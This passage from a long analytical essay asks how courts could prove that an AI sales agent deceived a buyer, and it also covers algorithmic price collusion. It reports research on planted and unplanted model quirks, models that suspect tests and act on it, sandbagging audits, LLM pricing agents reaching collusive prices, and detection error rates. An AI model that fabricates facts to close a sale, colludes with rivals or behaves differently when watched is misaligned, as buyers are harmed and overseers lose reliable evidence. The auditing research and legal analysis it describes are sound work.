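An expert could therefore report anything from almost no reward hacking to a great deal of it without saying anything false. A short abstract of the related test, with no transcripts, produced most of the increase in scores, so the auditor probably benefited from a clearer idea of what to provoke. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used a different description of reward hacking, but a set of real codebases still lowered the scores in three of four pairings of auditor and target. They found no consistent effect on compliance with harmful instructions or giving in to a user's pressure, the other two behaviours they tested.

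It is unclear why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have made the auditor less inventive, and the audit missed something as a result. Or it may have made the scenario more realistic, and the target may cheat less when its work looks real, in which case the lower score is more accurate. In the machinery case, the buyer's expert might give an auditor a folder of complaints while the dealer's expert gives it ordinary sales files. A court should ask to see every configuration each expert tried.

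### Aims that nobody planted

The sales agent's supposed aim differs from these examples because nobody planted it deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours produced by training focused on one trait may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

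Four internal tools still gave very different results depending on how the quirk was trained into the model. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage instead of adding it afterwards, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Copying a quirk to another model by training it on the first model's answers made interpretation even harder. The models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the exact rates may not apply to a commercial sales agent. But the results are a good reason to distrust any single success rate measured on planted behaviours.

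In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for something unexpected in a model's replies, edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

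Another model invented a file name because its instructions required it to write "NO other text" besides a command. When the investigator removed that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. The sales agent might have invented the inspection for a similar reason, if the dealer had told it to answer in one short sentence and never mention internal records. An expert who saw only a fabrication feature might mistake the effect of a badly written instruction for a plan to deceive.

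Karvonen and colleagues then had other AI models predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and after another model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools affected individual predictions, but their helpful and misleading outputs roughly cancelled out.

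These tools had all helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model although nobody has mentioned it, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the conversation. A tool's output may mention both the empty inspection file and the urge to reassure the buyer without connecting them. When an edit changed a behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

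This is strong evidence against relying on a tool's reading to explain why the agent wrote a sentence, but the study did not test steering, because the predictors could read activations but not change them. Every behaviour in the study also had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal. Inspectors most need internal tools when no edit can settle the matter, such as when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those cases too. In the case of the used machine, the expert can still edit the prompt, and a full investigation of this kind cost Karvonen and colleagues only $1 to $2.

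Results from planted behaviours may apply better to anything the dealer added, because a dealer who fine-tuned the agent on a narrow set of successful sales did something close to what the researchers did. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difference in activations between a narrowly trained model and its original often revealed what the training had added, though less so when the training data included unrelated material. The buyer's expert could compare the dealer's agent with the developer's original model in the same way. The tendency to invent inspections would probably be harder to find if it came from the developer's own training. Internal evidence may therefore point to dealers more often than developers, even when the developer is at fault.

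### Internal evidence in developers' reports

Developers already use these tools on models whose aims nobody knows. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users. The low figure for real conversations makes it less likely that the describing model reports such suspicions regardless of what Claude is doing.

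Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes an analysis of the model's internals when discussing the reliability of the alignment assessment. In November, the company reported a more ambitious measurement for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with internal tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

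That score is a claim about causes, and Karvonen and colleagues found that these tools are bad at showing causes. The judge may have had better evidence than their predictors did, but it could also have inferred that suspicion led to a decision just because signs of suspicion appeared near it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

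Steering could help here, because a developer can weaken the direction associated with suspecting a test and run the same audit again. If the dealer's expert did this and the sales agent began inventing inspections only after the change, the expert would have to work out whether the change had removed the agent's caution about being watched or damaged its ability to read the file.

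## Pricing algorithms and collusion

Competition lawyers and economists have dealt with a similar problem in simpler programs that set prices. Some have proposed holding firms liable if their programs are disposed to punish competitors for cutting prices, and others have developed statistical tests for collusion.

Suppose the machinery dealer lets a program set its prices, and a rival across town does the same. The dealers never speak to each other. Each program learns from its own sales, and after some months both charge $10,000 for a machine that used to sell for $8,000. Buyers pay as much as if the dealers had secretly agreed on the price, but the dealers may not have broken any law.

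### High prices without an agreement

US cartel law prohibits agreements to limit competition. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains that courts define an agreement as a shared state of mind, such as a "meeting of minds", and in practice look for evidence that the firms communicated. It is legal for firms to keep prices high just by watching each other, partly because judges can't see a manager's strategy and partly because there is no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

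Harrington argues that firms whose programs learn to collude are also within the law, because the managers did not foresee the collusion and so had no shared understanding. Harrington doubts that courts would find a shared understanding between the programs, partly because of Searle's argument that computers don't understand anything. Brambilla's *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2025) discusses a similar gap in EU law.

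In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing programs in a simulated market consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be in each situation, usually picks the best one, and occasionally experiments. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Harrington describes an earlier version from 2018 with two possible prices and 1,000 simulations of a million periods each. The programs competed 18.3% of the time and used some form of collusive strategy more than half the time. They took 165,000 periods on average to learn to collude, or about 115 days if prices change every minute.

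Other economists disputed what the programs had learned. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argued that the simulations did not show that Q-learning systematically finds collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that programs can reach similarly high prices because they experiment too little. A high price may therefore result from a collusive strategy or from poor learning.

Q-learning needs long, costly training, which limits its use by real firms. Language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run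 profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated the profit goal, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With costs of 1 per unit, competing firms in this market would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but repeating the profit goal led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopolist's, and to profits close to a monopoly's. The main results also held for the newer GPT-5.2. Neither version asked for collusion, so a regulator could not have detected it by searching the instructions for such a request.

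The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their written plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents therefore act on such a plan when they have one. But the 239 sentences came from a total of 88,419, so it is unclear how often concern about price wars kept prices high in the original runs.

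### Banning a strategy

Harrington defines collusion by the strategy behind the prices, because prices can be high for other reasons, such as a legal minimum. In a collusive strategy, a firm rewards its rivals for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing programs that use such a strategy, and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under its power over unfair methods of competition.

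If a firm were liable because its pricing program would retaliate against a rival's price cut, the liability would depend on a disposition. When the threat of retaliation works, nobody cuts prices and the retaliation never happens, so sales records may contain no trace of it. A manager's plan to retaliate exists only in the manager's head, and the manager can lie about it. An investigator can, however, copy a program, show it an invented price cut and see what it charges next.

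Harrington suggests either reading a pricing program's code or testing the program with chosen inputs. An investigator can read a Q-learning program's strategy from its table, which shows the preferred price in every situation. Harrington accepts that this won't work for deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models. For a deep learning program, the investigator would compare the prices it sets when inputs differ only in the rival's past prices. A program that keeps learning may also have changed since the suspicious prices appeared.

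*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) develops a test of this kind. The auditor queries frozen copies of the firms' programs and draws a map of how each set of prices would lead to the next. In simulations with Q-learning, a standard measure of collusive profit was strongly correlated with both the number of sets of prices that led directly to the point where prices settled and the extent to which routes across the map ran through a single point.

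Deciding which responses to ban is harder. A dealer that cuts its price after a rival does may simply be competing for customers. Harrington therefore proposes simulating many markets to find properties that are common in collusive programs and rare in competitive ones. A good ban would have a high likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it catches a collusive program divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. If it caught 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones, the ratio would be 20. Harrington expects that high ratios are possible because programs can estimate demand and adjust to market conditions without punishing rivals.

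### Measuring regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't examine the strategy at all. It uses the prices and sales that a program records while in use, and measures the seller's regret. Regret is the extra profit per round that the seller could have made by replacing its prices with better ones, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same:

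R = the largest possible average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)], where u(p) = (p − c) × x(p)

Here p is the price charged, c is the seller's cost, and x(p) is the share of buyers who buy from this seller at that price. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example $10,000 with $8,000, and R uses whichever rule would have earned the most.

Suppose each dealer must charge either $10,000 or $8,000 for a machine that costs it $4,000. The table shows the share of buyers who choose the first dealer and that dealer's average profit per potential buyer.

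| First dealer's price | Rival charges $10,000 | Rival charges $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% buy, $3,000 profit | 10% buy, $600 profit |
| $8,000 | 90% buy, $3,600 profit | 50% buy, $2,000 profit |

If both dealers charge $10,000, the first dealer makes $3,000 but could have made $3,600 by undercutting its rival, so its regret is $600. If both charge $8,000, the first dealer would have made less by charging more, so its regret is zero.

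A colluding dealer gives up the extra $600 that a competing dealer would take, because it expects its rival to retaliate. The test detects this by leaving retaliation out of the calculation. If all sellers have almost no regret, none could gain much by changing only its own prices, which is how Hartline and colleagues define competitive pricing. Each seller can pass the test whatever the others do.

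The comparison must allow a separate replacement for each price the seller charged. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, so it offers them a low price and charges everyone else a collusive one. The seller could have earned more by lowering only the collusive price. A simpler measure of regret would not detect this, because no single price charged to all buyers would have earned the seller more.

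An auditor can't observe regret directly, because the records show only how many buyers accepted the price they saw. The program therefore has to try other prices at random and record how likely it was to choose each one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that this number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

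The program tries each of k possible prices, the highest of which is p_max, with a probability of at least π. A seller with regret of at most r has a probability of at least 1 − α of passing the test, and a seller with regret of at least 2r has a probability of at least 1 − α of failing it.

Suppose each program picks its less common price a tenth of the time. A colluding dealer facing a rival at $10,000 would then have a regret of $540, and a competing dealer facing a rival at $8,000 would have one of $140. Setting r at $250 would separate them. With α at 5%, the formula gives about 7.9 million rounds, or 15 years at one round per minute. Fewer might be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the test suits online markets with very frequent sales. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends making low regret a legal requirement. Halving the permitted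 regret also quadruples its estimate of the data needed.

The test measures what the program did, not what it was disposed to do. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They show that no test using only the recorded data could detect the disposition to collude in this case.

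### Innocent sellers that fail and colluding sellers that pass

A dealer that always charges $8,000 would fail the refined test, even though this is the competitive price. The dealer has no record of what would have happened at $10,000, so the test uses the worst case the data allow, which is that everyone who paid $8,000 would also have paid $10,000. This gives a regret of $1,000. To pass, the dealer would have to try the higher price on some customers.

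A seller can also have high regret because its program is bad at finding profitable prices, or because it deliberately charges too little. Hartline and colleagues respond that good programs are readily available and that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. This argument is fair to a large online retailer, but less fair to a dealer that keeps prices low for longtime customers.

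Colluding sellers can pass the test if the auditor doesn't know their costs, because the test uses whichever plausible cost makes their regret lowest. If the machine might have cost the dealer $5,500, the dealer would earn $2,250 either by charging $10,000 or by undercutting the rival, so the colluding dealer would have no regret.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning programs. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003, low enough to pass a threshold of 0.006. Regulators would therefore need to investigate sellers' costs as well. The programs also kept no record of each other's prices, so they had no punishment strategy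 that Harrington's ban would cover.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a group of sellers that coordinate even though each one's prices look competitive when viewed separately. Real sellers make mistakes, so an auditor has to tolerate some regret (profit lost by not choosing better prices). The paper proves that an audit lenient enough to pass honest sellers who make mistakes would also pass this group.

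Language models make Harrington's approach harder to apply. Fish and colleagues' agents based their prices on 100 periods of history and their own written plans, and an investigator could test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. As with the sales agent, good behaviour in those tests might not carry over to other situations. The regret test avoids this problem by using real sales.

### What California and New York have enacted

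Neither California nor New York has adopted Harrington's ban or a regret test. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", which according to the law firm Lathrop GPM means any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence prices. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Smith, points out that using one is illegal only as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. The law also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It makes it easier for plaintiffs to survive a motion to dismiss, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

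Two dealers whose separate programs learned to collude would probably not be liable under this law. If both rented the same language model and gave it each other's prices, a court might find that they used a common pricing algorithm, but the buyer would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's ban on algorithmic rent-setting took effect on 15 December 2025 and, according to Multifamily Dive, was the first such ban by a state. Newsday reports that it covers software that recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels. RealPage, which sells such software, sued. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge blocked enforcement of part of the law, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates protected speech. According to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software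 Law*, the state has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

A separate New York law requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. A federal court dismissed a free-speech challenge to the law in October 2025 (Orrick, *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law*, 2025).

### Applying a regret test to the sales agent

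The regret test is possible because a pricing program chooses from a short list of prices, an auditor who knows the seller's cost can calculate the profit from each sale, and online sellers can record millions of sales. The sales agent can write any sentence, but an auditor could sort its replies into those that claim an inspection and those that don't. The auditor would have less data, though, because a used-machinery dealer may have only a few hundred relevant conversations a year. The developer might have millions, but they would come from dealers with different instructions and files.

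Profit is also the wrong measure for the sales agent. A pricing program that maximizes profit given its rivals' prices is behaving competitively, but a sales agent that maximizes profit may be lying. An agent that admits to hesitant buyers that it has no inspection record loses sales and has high regret, while one that invents an inspection whenever this helps has zero regret. An auditor who instead treated low regret as suspicious would also flag an agent that repeats a profitable stock phrase and one whose machines had all passed inspection.

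The auditor could rule out the last explanation by checking the files, but would still have to distinguish a lie from a habit. Hartline and colleagues did not need this distinction, because buyers pay the same high price whether a program reached it by strategy or by poor learning. A claim for deceit does need it, because the claim depends on what the agent knew and intended.

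## Proving a hidden disposition in court

The buyer of the used machine can file a claim with just a repair bill and a screenshot of the agent's statement about the inspection. In US federal courts, a plaintiff who alleges fraud must describe the false statement and its circumstances in detail, but can allege the speaker's knowledge and intent in general terms. To prove knowledge and intent, the buyer will need evidence that the dealer and the developer hold.

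The dealer may first claim that the screenshot is fake. A party offering a document normally needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a stricter draft rule for suspected AI fabrications. Under this rule, the dealer would have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the buyer would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic. Judge Jesse Furman's committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. The dealer's own chat log, if the dealer still has it, would usually show whether the screenshot is genuine.

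### Finding and keeping the system that acted

The buyer next has to learn what produced the sentence. The buyer's expert needs the exact version of the weights, the dealer's instructions on that day, the inspection file as the agent received it, the settings that control randomness and any written reasoning. The product name doesn't identify the version, because a developer can replace the model without changing the name. If the dealer rents the model over the internet, the developer holds some of these items. A developer that is not a defendant doesn't have to supply them unless the buyer obtains a subpoena.

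US companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the buyer's lawyer should write to both companies immediately and list what they must keep. If a company carelessly loses electronic records, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A buyer who wants to use that assumption to help prove the agent's intent may therefore have to show that the dealer lost the records deliberately.

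The model may outlast the logs. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That wouldn't help if the dealer had fine-tuned its own version and then deleted it.

Courts can order AI companies to preserve and hand over records on a very large scale. In the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

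The publishers were looking for copies of their articles. The machinery buyer would want other customers' conversations to find out how often the agent invents inspections. Those conversations also include sales in which the agent told the truth, which the expert needs to measure how often a method wrongly classifies an honest agent as dishonest.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

Courts already have ways to let one side examine the other's software without giving away trade secrets. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model protective order under which the owner puts its source code on a secured computer with no internet connection. The other side's approved experts can read the code there and request limited paper printouts, but cannot otherwise copy it. Authors who sued OpenAI agreed to inspect its training data under similar terms. In *State v. Pickett*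 (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant access under a protective order to the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. The program's maker had objected that the code was a trade secret.

An expert who received a language model on these terms would have billions of numbers to examine in a locked room. To learn anything from them, the expert has to run the model, edit the conversation and record the activations, and a large model needs far more computing power than one isolated machine provides. The developer could run the expert's tests on its own computers, but it would see every test, including those whose results hurt the buyer's case. A neutral technician could run the tests instead. Federal judges can also appoint their own experts, though they seldom do.

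Finding an expert is harder when the developer can object to the choice. The Northern California order requires a party to disclose its expert's identity and recent employers before the expert sees confidential material. A developer would have good reason to refuse an engineer from a competing laboratory. But many of the people who know how to inspect a frontier model work for such laboratories, and many others depend on developers for access or funding. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats auditor independence as one of the main institutional difficulties of regulating AI by audit. In a lawsuit, each side will challenge the independence of the other's expert.

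### What developers show to outsiders

Outside reviews of developers' safety claims give some idea of how much depends on private material. In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

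The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A litigant who relied on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic used its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material.

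In litigation, a defendant cannot veto the opposing expert's report, and each side can demand the facts behind the other expert's opinion. A judge can seal those facts to keep them from the public, but the opposing lawyers and their approved experts can still test them. The buyer therefore can't just give the jury a reviewer's conclusion based on examples that only the developer and the reviewer have seen.

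Experts may still disagree even with fuller access. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had access to extensive private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

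A company can also fail to find evidence in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which it discovered only while assembling material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access.

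The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. In a lawsuit, the buyer's lawyer should ask how the dealer searched its logs, what it left out, and whether the search tool was built on the same model that sold the machine.

### Getting the method before a jury

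Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Furman explains that a 2023 amendment put the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule's text because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

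In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that judges can consider when assessing an expert's method: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method need not satisfy every item. Some US states use other tests.

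A replay of the sale would do fairly well, because the dealer's expert can repeat it. Its weak point is the error rate, which the buyer's expert could estimate by replaying sales where the reason for the agent's statement is already known. A list of internal features would do worse, because different autoencoders can produce different lists.

General acceptance will be difficult to show for any broad claim about an AI system's aims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the field has "no settled methods" for finding out whether AI systems might resist human control as they grow more powerful. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. The buyer can avoid much of this trouble by asking only whether this agent tells hesitant buyers about inspections that are missing from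 the file. An expert can test that without a general theory of AI motives.

The judge can also exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert would be open to that objection if they relied on success in detecting behaviours planted in research models to draw a confident conclusion about a commercial sales agent. A careful expert might testify only that the agent claimed in a given number of replays that an inspection had taken place and, when asked separately, answered that it had no record of one. The jury could then decide what the agent intended, if the law allowed jurors to attribute an intention to it.

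Federal courts don't let a party prove that a person lied on one occasion by showing that he is dishonest, although they may admit his earlier lies to show intent or rule out a mistake. That restriction covers "a person's character", and an AI agent isn't a person, so a court might admit evidence of the agent's other conversations more freely, perhaps treating them like earlier failures of the same product. The buyer would still have to show that those conversations were similar enough to matter.

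### AI evidence without an expert

The buyer might try to save money by running an AI investigator, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench, and offering its printed report to the court. If a human expert relied on the report, Rule 702 would apply. Furman notes that the rule does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. The hearsay rule, which limits the use of out-of-court statements, probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

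Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to the report itself. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. That draft, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought this was too broad.

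The committee's redraft of May 2026 covers only AI. It requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until specialists had examined it and helped determine whether courts need such a rule. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium on this for October 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was more than three years away at the earliest.

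The draft's explanatory note is still useful because a judge could ask many of the same questions under Rule 702. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unreliable. The party offering the output can overcome this with an expert who describes the system's training and produces validation studies showing a low error rate. The error rate is the figure most obviously missing for an AI investigator looking for hidden dispositions.

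None of this stops the buyer from using the agent's original message, because the buyer offers it as the alleged wrong, not as an expert's opinion.

### What an audit finding is worth

Suppose the judge admits an audit, and the auditor reports that the agent has a disposition to invent inspections. The probability that the report is right depends on π, the probability of the disposition before the audit; d, the rate at which the audit detects it when it is present; and f, the rate of false alarms when it is absent. Bayes' rule gives:

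P(disposition | finding) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have the disposition, so that π is 10%. The best tool in AuditBench helped investigators identify planted behaviours 58% of the time. At that rate, the audit would flag 58 of the 100. If it also flagged 5% of the 900 agents without the disposition, it would add 45 false alarms, and 58 of its 103 findings (56%) would be correct. If it flagged 20% of those 900, only 58 of its 238 findings (24%) would be correct.

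A clean result is also limited evidence that an agent lacks the disposition. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit would clear 855 agents without the disposition and 42 with it, so nearly 5% of the cleared agents would have it.

| Probability before the audit | False-alarm rate | After a finding | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 56% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 92% | 31% |
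| 50% | 20% | 74% | 34% |

The starting probabilities and the false-alarm rates are assumptions, since Sheshadri and colleagues included no clean models in their benchmark. The 58% is also too high for this purpose, because each investigator had ten guesses.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave auditors a mixture of models that deliberately underperformed on tests and models that did not. The auditors could not reliably tell them apart. Extra training brought out the underperforming models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which would make them appear to have underperformed deliberately. The study tested for concealed ability, so its results do not provide a false-alarm rate for testing whether an AI sales agent is lying.

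The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* comes closer to supplying both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. It detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but would flag about a third of honest twenty-turn conversations if its errors were independent. If the probability of falsification was 10% before the test, a flag on such a conversation would then raise it to only about 16%.

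The starting probability can rise if the buyer has other evidence, such as complaints from three earlier customers. But the expert must not count those complaints twice. If the auditor read them first and looked for what they described, the finding partly repeats the complaints.

### Meeting the standard of proof

In most civil cases the buyer has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Many US states, including Wisconsin, require clear and convincing evidence of deceit, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts attach no official percentages to the stricter standards, so the table uses 75% and 95% for illustration. It keeps the detection rate at 58% and the starting probability at 10%. It also uses the 3/n rule to estimate how many clean models the audit would have to clear without a false alarm.

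| Standard | Probability needed | Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Clean models needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 6.4% | 47 |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 2.1% | 140 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 0.34% | 885 |

Since AuditBench has 56 models, a benchmark with 47 or even 140 independent clean models seems achievable. A prosecutor who wanted to rely mainly on an audit would need a much larger benchmark, with models that resemble the agent on trial.

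Proving the disposition would not be enough to establish deceit. The buyer has to show what happened in one conversation, and an agent that tends to invent inspections may also sometimes misread a serial number. Incriminating reasoning written by the agent can be direct evidence of what happened. If the logs and the results of the expert's edits to the conversation support that evidence, the buyer might meet the civil standard of proof without an audit of the agent's general tendencies.

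The dealer has no equally strong way to prove that the agent lacks the disposition. A clean trace, clean test results and a probe that detects nothing are consistent with both an honest agent and one that lies in circumstances nobody tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" if it is pervasive. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects. An agent that lies only to hesitant buyers would have this kind of context-dependent disposition.

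An audit that finds the disposition is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a finding raises the probability of the disposition above 50% if it started above about 8%, while a clean result lowers it below 50% only if it started below about 69%. An audit can therefore prove the case for a buyer whose other evidence is weak, but it helps a dealer much less when customers have already made convincing complaints.

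If the buyer bears the burden of proof, uncertainty favours the dealer and the developer. A dealer whose agent left no readable reasoning will often win, whether or not the agent lied, and a developer that keeps few records becomes harder to sue. Courts can punish a company for deliberately destroying evidence more easily than for never creating it.

If the developer had to prove that its model lacks the disposition, the result would depend heavily on how likely the court thought the disposition was before considering any audit. At 10%, the developer would meet the ordinary civil standard without an audit. At 80%, the disposition would remain more likely than not even after a clean audit. If the law required near certainty, careful and careless developers alike would mostly lose, which would amount to strict liability.

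The dealer's burden would be easier to meet if a court asked it to explain this one statement rather than prove that its agent has no tendency to deceive. If the agent had misread a serial number, the dealer could show this with the report for the other machine, the log of the agent opening that report, and a replay with the number corrected.

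## What proof costs and how this bears on the choice of rule

Logs, experts and replays cost money, and the buyer of the used machine has to spend much of it before he knows whether he will win. If he thinks only about money, he will sue when the award he can expect is larger than his costs. With q as his chance of winning, D as the damages and c as his own costs, the condition is:

qD > c

If proving the agent's aim cost $500,000 and succeeded 40% of the time, suing would be worthwhile only for damages above $1.25 million. A buyer who lost $40,000 would recover an average of $16,000 before costs, so he would drop the claim even if the agent had lied to him.

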